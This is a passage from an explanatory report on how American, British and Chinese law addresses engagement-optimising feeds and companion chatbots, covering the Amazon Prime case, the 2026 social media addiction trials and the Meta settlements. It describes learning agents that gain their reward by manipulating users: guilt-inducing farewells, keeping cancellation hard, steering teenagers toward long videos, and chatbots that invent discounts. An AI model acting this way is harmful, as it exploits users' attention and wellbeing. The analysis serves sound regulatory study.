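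The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first breach of Section 5. Online subscriptions are an exception, because a first breach of the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 can bring civil penalties. The act requires sellers to disclose a subscription's terms clearly, get informed consent before charging, and offer a simple way to stop the charges.

#### The Amazon case

The FTC used both laws against Amazon in 2023 (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). It alleged that Amazon hid Prime's cost and automatic renewal, and that one button for declining Prime read "No, I don't want Free Shipping". To cancel, members had to go through a long process that Amazon called "Iliad".

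Shortly before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the 2010 law by taking customers' billing details before disclosing the terms. Amazon settled on the trial's second day, 25 September 2025, for a $1 billion penalty and up to $1.5 billion in refunds, according to Alston & Bird (2025). The jury therefore never decided the remaining claims. About 35 million customers were affected and could get up to $51 each, Fortune (2025) reported. The settlement also sets rules for how Amazon enrolls members and lets them cancel. Amazon said it had "always followed the law", according to TheWrap's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Allegations*.

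The FTC's complaint accused Amazon's managers, not a learning agent, of slowing or rejecting easier ways to cancel because these hurt revenue. An agent rewarded for continued memberships could keep cancellation difficult without any manager deciding to do so. The 2010 law would still apply, since it concerns whether cancelling is simple, regardless of who made it difficult.

#### The "click to cancel" rule

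In 2024, the FTC adopted a general rule that cancelling a subscription must be as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the FTC had skipped a required preliminary analysis of the rule's effects, according to Subscription Insider's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Click-to-Cancel Vacatur*.

The ruling brought back a version from 1973. That version covers only plans in which a seller announces the next item and sends it unless the customer declines, as some book clubs do, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*. On 11 March 2026, the FTC asked for comments by 13 April on whether to write a new rule, according to Gibson Dunn's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur* (2026). This step comes before a proposal. The FTC has kept winning settlements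 under the two existing laws, and about 30 states have acted themselves, according to Jones Day's *FTC Revives Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026).

#### The inquiry into companion chatbots

In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies (Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI) to explain how they test their chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. The commissioners voted 3–0 to issue the orders under a power to collect information for a study. The orders don't accuse the companies of breaking the law.

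According to Loeb & Loeb, the questions included how the companies make money from user engagement, how they turn users' messages into replies, how they approve characters, and what they monitor after release. Full answers could show whether companion apps' replies that delay a goodbye come from engagement training or from something else, which De Freitas and colleagues couldn't learn by testing the apps from outside.

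### State laws and the right to free speech

California's SB 976 and New York's SAFE for Kids Act, both signed in 2024, bar platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. Roughly, the laws cover any feed that chooses or orders posts using information about the user or the user's device, whether or not it is addictive. A chronological feed of accounts the user follows is allowed. A feed run by a context-free bandit algorithm also appears to be allowed.

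NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, challenged the California law under the First Amendment, which protects a publisher's choice of what to print. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court had said that this protection extends to a platform that arranges posts by its own content standards. The Court left open whether it also covers feeds that respond only to how users behave, which is close to how many learning agents work.

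In September 2025, a federal appeals court declined to block California's feed rules for all platforms, partly because the decision depends on how each platform's algorithm works. It did block a requirement to hide like counts by default. Companies then began to sue individually. Meta's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) opened its case against California's attorney general that November.

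Under these cases, the more a company says that its feed only gives users what they click on, the weaker its claim to be expressing anything. But if it says that the feed expresses its own judgement, it becomes easier to hold responsible for the results. In 2024, another appeals court ruled that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech and that it could be sued over them.

Until January 2027, the California law covers only users whom a platform knows to be minors. It is then due to require age checks. New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general completes the detailed rules, which she proposed in September 2025.

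California's SB 243 has applied to companion chatbots since 1 January 2026. Operators must say that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for users who mention suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a breach can sue. Before passing the law, legislators removed the provision that most closely addressed what an engagement-trained agent learns to do, a restriction on rewards given at unpredictable intervals to keep users engaged.

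Rules will be harder to enforce for chatbots than for feeds. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Belli (2026), who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, points out that outsiders can collect what a feed shows, but only the user and the company see a chatbot's conversation. Belli adds that the main laws on testing AI, including California's SB 53, let companies choose their own methods and definitions of harmful behaviour.

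### The trials of 2026

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online companies from liability for what other people post. Lawyers for young people who say that social media harmed them have therefore blamed features that work the same way whatever the content, such as autoplay and infinite scroll, rather than particular posts.

| Case | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A young woman against Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | Jury found negligence in March and awarded $6 million | Both companies appealed in July |
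| New Mexico against Meta | Jury set $375 million in penalties in March; judge ordered $567 million more in August | Meta said it would appeal the August ruling |
| 51 attorneys general against Meta, Oakland | Settled in August, a week into the trial | In effect since 27 August |
| Two teenagers against four companies, Los Angeles | All four settled, the last on 2 November | No verdict |

#### The Los Angeles verdict

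The plaintiff in the first Los Angeles case, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, said she became addicted to social media as a child and that this worsened her mental health. The jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in the harm, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Scientific American (2026) reports that the negligence lay in the design of features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, and in the failure to warn users of the risks.

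In June, the trial judge refused both companies a new trial. The appeals court may consider whether Section 230 should have kept out some of the evidence, as both companies argued throughout the trial. YouTube also argued that it isn't a social media platform.

The verdict concerns one person, so it doesn't show how often such designs cause harm. Scientific American cites evidence that young people who use social media in moderation report higher well-being than those who don't use it.

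Thousands of similar lawsuits are pending, and the courts chose a few as test cases. The next two teenagers selected settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district settled with every company, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). Meta settled with the last of the two accusers in the second Los Angeles trial after jury selection had begun. CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* (2026) reports that Snap then settled too. A jury has therefore decided only one of these personal cases, Kaley's.

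#### The states' settlement with Meta

The states alleged that Meta had used its technology to "entice, engage, and ultimately ensnare" young people, had misled the public about the risks, and had illegally collected data from children under 13. Meta denies the allegations and admitted nothing in the settlement, which a federal judge approved on 26 August, according to PPC Land (2026). Meta could pay about $17 billion over ten years, but about $5 billion of this depends on whether Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept similar duties. Florida and New Mexico did not join the settlement, and Florida's attorney general called the sum "peanuts" (quoted in *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*, Canadian Lawyer).

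The main terms for users under 18, listed by the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), are:

- a limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 am, which only a parent can lift
- no notifications from 10 pm to 7 am or during school hours, with a few exceptions
- hidden like counts
- the option of a feed that isn't personalised.

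The first three apply by default, so they don't depend on settings that few people ever find. But teenagers get the personalised feed unless they or their parents switch. Meta must offer the switch every 90 days and can't make either answer more prominent. Autoplay also stays on unless someone turns it off.

None of the terms changes the reward itself, but the daily limit caps how much of it an agent can get from each user. This protects the heaviest users but leaves the incentive in place for everyone else. Suppose the reward is minutes of use. A girl who would otherwise watch for three hours now brings in 120 minutes, and the agent gains nothing by making her more compulsive. A boy who watches for 40 minutes can still bring in 80 more, so the agent has as much reason as before to draw him in.

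An agent could also gain from the exceptions to the limit. Videos of at least 22 minutes don't count, so an agent rewarded for total watch time would learn to recommend them. The negotiators seem to have foreseen some of this, because Meta can't suggest long videos or messaging to a teenager who has just reached the limit, and a short video padded with silence doesn't qualify as long.

#### The New Mexico judgment

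New Mexico's case against Meta had two stages, according to New Mexico Courts' *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). A jury first considered whether Meta had broken the state's unfair practices law. PPC Land reports that the jury counted 75,000 violations at $5,000 each. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then considered whether the platforms were a public nuisance, a legal category covering harms to a whole community.

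Of the American rulings in these cases, the New Mexico judge's ruling against Meta comes closest to blaming the reward itself. He wrote that the platforms were a nuisance because their "purpose and effect is to optimize engagement", including in ways that damage teenagers' health (quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Fines Meta $567M For Creating 'Nuisance'*). Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, report that he compared the platforms to factories and the harm to children to pollution.

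The order limits under-18s to 90 hours a month, about three hours a day, restricts notifications and Meta's chatbots, and requires warnings. It applies only in New Mexico and sets no deadline. The judge refused any relief on "the design and implementation of Meta's algorithms", according to a passage quoted in the blog post *Meta Pays 567 Million Dollars* (rawveg, 2026). The post argues that the ruling leaves the objective that produced the harm unchanged.

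The law on nuisance may explain some of this caution. According to IAPP, a nuisance order can only remedy harms that the evidence shows are continuing, or risks that are highly probable. A judge can verify that an app locks after 90 hours, but to order a change to the reward, the judge would have to say what should replace engagement and how to tell whether the replacement was safer. Researchers haven't settled those questions.

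In October, another New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a case about Facebook users' data, not addictive design (ABC News, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion*, 2026).

### Britain

British law on unfair commercial practices began as a copy of the EU's 2005 directive. In April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced that law with similar rules, which keep the directive's general test and its ban on false deadlines.

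The main change is that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can now decide for itself that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Before, it had to go to court or persuade the company to change.

The CMA had already used this older approach against countdown clocks. In July 2024, the discount site Wowcher agreed to stop using misleading timers. It also agreed to credit customers with about £4 million because it had signed many of them up for a paid membership using a pre-ticked box. In November 2025, the CMA opened its first eight investigations under the new powers. In one, it is examining whether time-limited sales at the furniture retailer Wayfair ended when the site said they would.

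This approach suits the news site, whose visitors decide to buy. It suits the woman with the late-night notifications less well, because the law was written around purchases and she loses sleep rather than money. In 2022 the CMA described 21 potentially harmful practices in *online choice architecture*, its term for how a site presents options. They range from defaults to false scarcity. Most concern what the visitor sees, although the CMA also discussed how companies use data to personalise their designs.

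The 2024 Act will also require subscription sellers to send reminders before renewals, make it easy to cancel, and allow a cooling-off period after a free trial turns into a paid contract. The government has postponed these rules more than once, and in 2025 it gave autumn 2026 as the earliest start date.

The CMA also issued guidance in March 2026 on AI agents that deal with consumers. Under this guidance, businesses are responsible for what their agents say and do, as they would be for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. If a shop's chatbot invents a discount or hides a customer's right to a refund, the shop can't blame the software or argue that nobody chose the tactic. The guidance doesn't require businesses to find out which tactics their agents have learned, but a business that never checks takes a larger risk.

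A separate law, the Online Safety Act 2023, covers children's feeds. Since July 2025, platforms whose recommender systems pose a risk to children have had to filter harmful content, such as posts that promote self-harm, out of children's feeds, though the filter doesn't change what the agent is rewarded for.

### China

China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022. Article 8 requires companies to review their algorithms regularly and forbids models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. Unlike the American state laws, it covers adults as well as children, and it regulates the model rather than a feature such as autoplay. Other articles require companies to let users turn off personalised recommendations and forbid them from setting unreasonably different prices based on customers' habits.

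Article 8 doesn't define addiction or say which rewards are acceptable. In 2023, a year after the rules took effect, Kuaishou published its method for training an agent to bring users back sooner. It used the method across its app, so it evidently didn't think the rules forbade rewarding an agent for return visits. The ban seems to limit extreme results while still letting companies train agents to increase engagement.

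The penalties are also small. Under the 2022 rules, the authorities can warn a company, order it to correct its algorithm, and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan, at most about $14,000. But regulators can also put pressure on companies in other ways, such as suspending a service or punishing a company under other laws.

There is some evidence of enforcement. In November 2024, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, joined three other agencies in starting a months-long campaign against addictive feeds, narrow recommendations and unfair pricing. The agencies told platforms to inspect their own algorithms and correct problems. But the regulator's best-known recent penalties, against Kuaishou, Weibo and Xiaohongshu in September 2025, concerned celebrity gossip and other unwelcome content in lists of popular topics. These penalties show that the regulator acts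 against what algorithms promote, but they provide little evidence of whether it checks for addiction.

Rules for children are more specific. Since 2021, China has let game companies offer minors only one hour of play a day, and only on Fridays, weekends and holidays. Official guidelines for a "minors' mode" on phones recommend daily limits by age, including two hours for 16- and 17-year-olds, the same limit as in Meta's settlement.

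In December 2025, the regulator published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human personality and form emotional relationships with users. The draft barred companies from designing them to cause addiction or dependence or to replace real relationships. It also prohibited emotional traps that lead users into unreasonable decisions, and required a reminder after two hours of continuous use. The final measures took effect in July 2026.

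Another provision required emotional companions to be easy to leave and barred them from obstructing a user who wants to go. This covers the guilt-inducing farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found on popular apps, and an inspector could test for them the way the researchers did. The ban on certain goals is harder to apply. A company that rewards longer conversations could say that its goal is enjoyment, and its agent could learn to create dependence anyway.

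### The interface, the target, the outcome or the user's age

| Measure | What it mainly regulates |
|---|---|
| US law on deceptive practices and subscriptions | The interface and its effect on buyers |
| California and New York feed laws | The data a feed uses, and the user's age |
| California's chatbot law | Disclosures, responses to risk and the user's age |
| Los Angeles verdict | The outcome for one user |
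| Meta's settlement and the New Mexico order | Hours, notifications and the user's age |
| British consumer law | The interface and its effect on buyers |
| China's 2022 algorithm rules | The model and its outcome |
| China's chatbot rules | The design goal, the interface and the user's age |

Rules about interfaces are the easiest to check because an inspector can visit a site and see whether the cancel button works. But a learning agent can get around them, just as it could get around the EU's proposed blacklist. Age rules protect a group that legislators agree needs protection, but they depend on accurate age checks and don't help adults who can't stop scrolling.

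Rules about outcomes make the company responsible for finding the harmful tactic, which helps when nobody chose that tactic. Damages could work like the penalties that researchers propose to subtract from an agent's reward, but the company would have to estimate the harm each choice is likely to cause and include that estimate in training. A $6 million verdict comes years after the clicks and doesn't identify which of them caused the harm, so a company may find it simpler to settle and leave the agent's reward unchanged.

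A rule about the target would address the incentive directly, but it would work only if someone outside the company could see the target. China requires many platforms to file information about their algorithms with the regulator. The FTC can demand internal records, as it did from the chatbot companies. Under the settlement with the states, Meta must give an independent auditor broad access to information, but the auditor's task is to check whether Meta keeps to the agreed limits, not to judge what the feed rewards.
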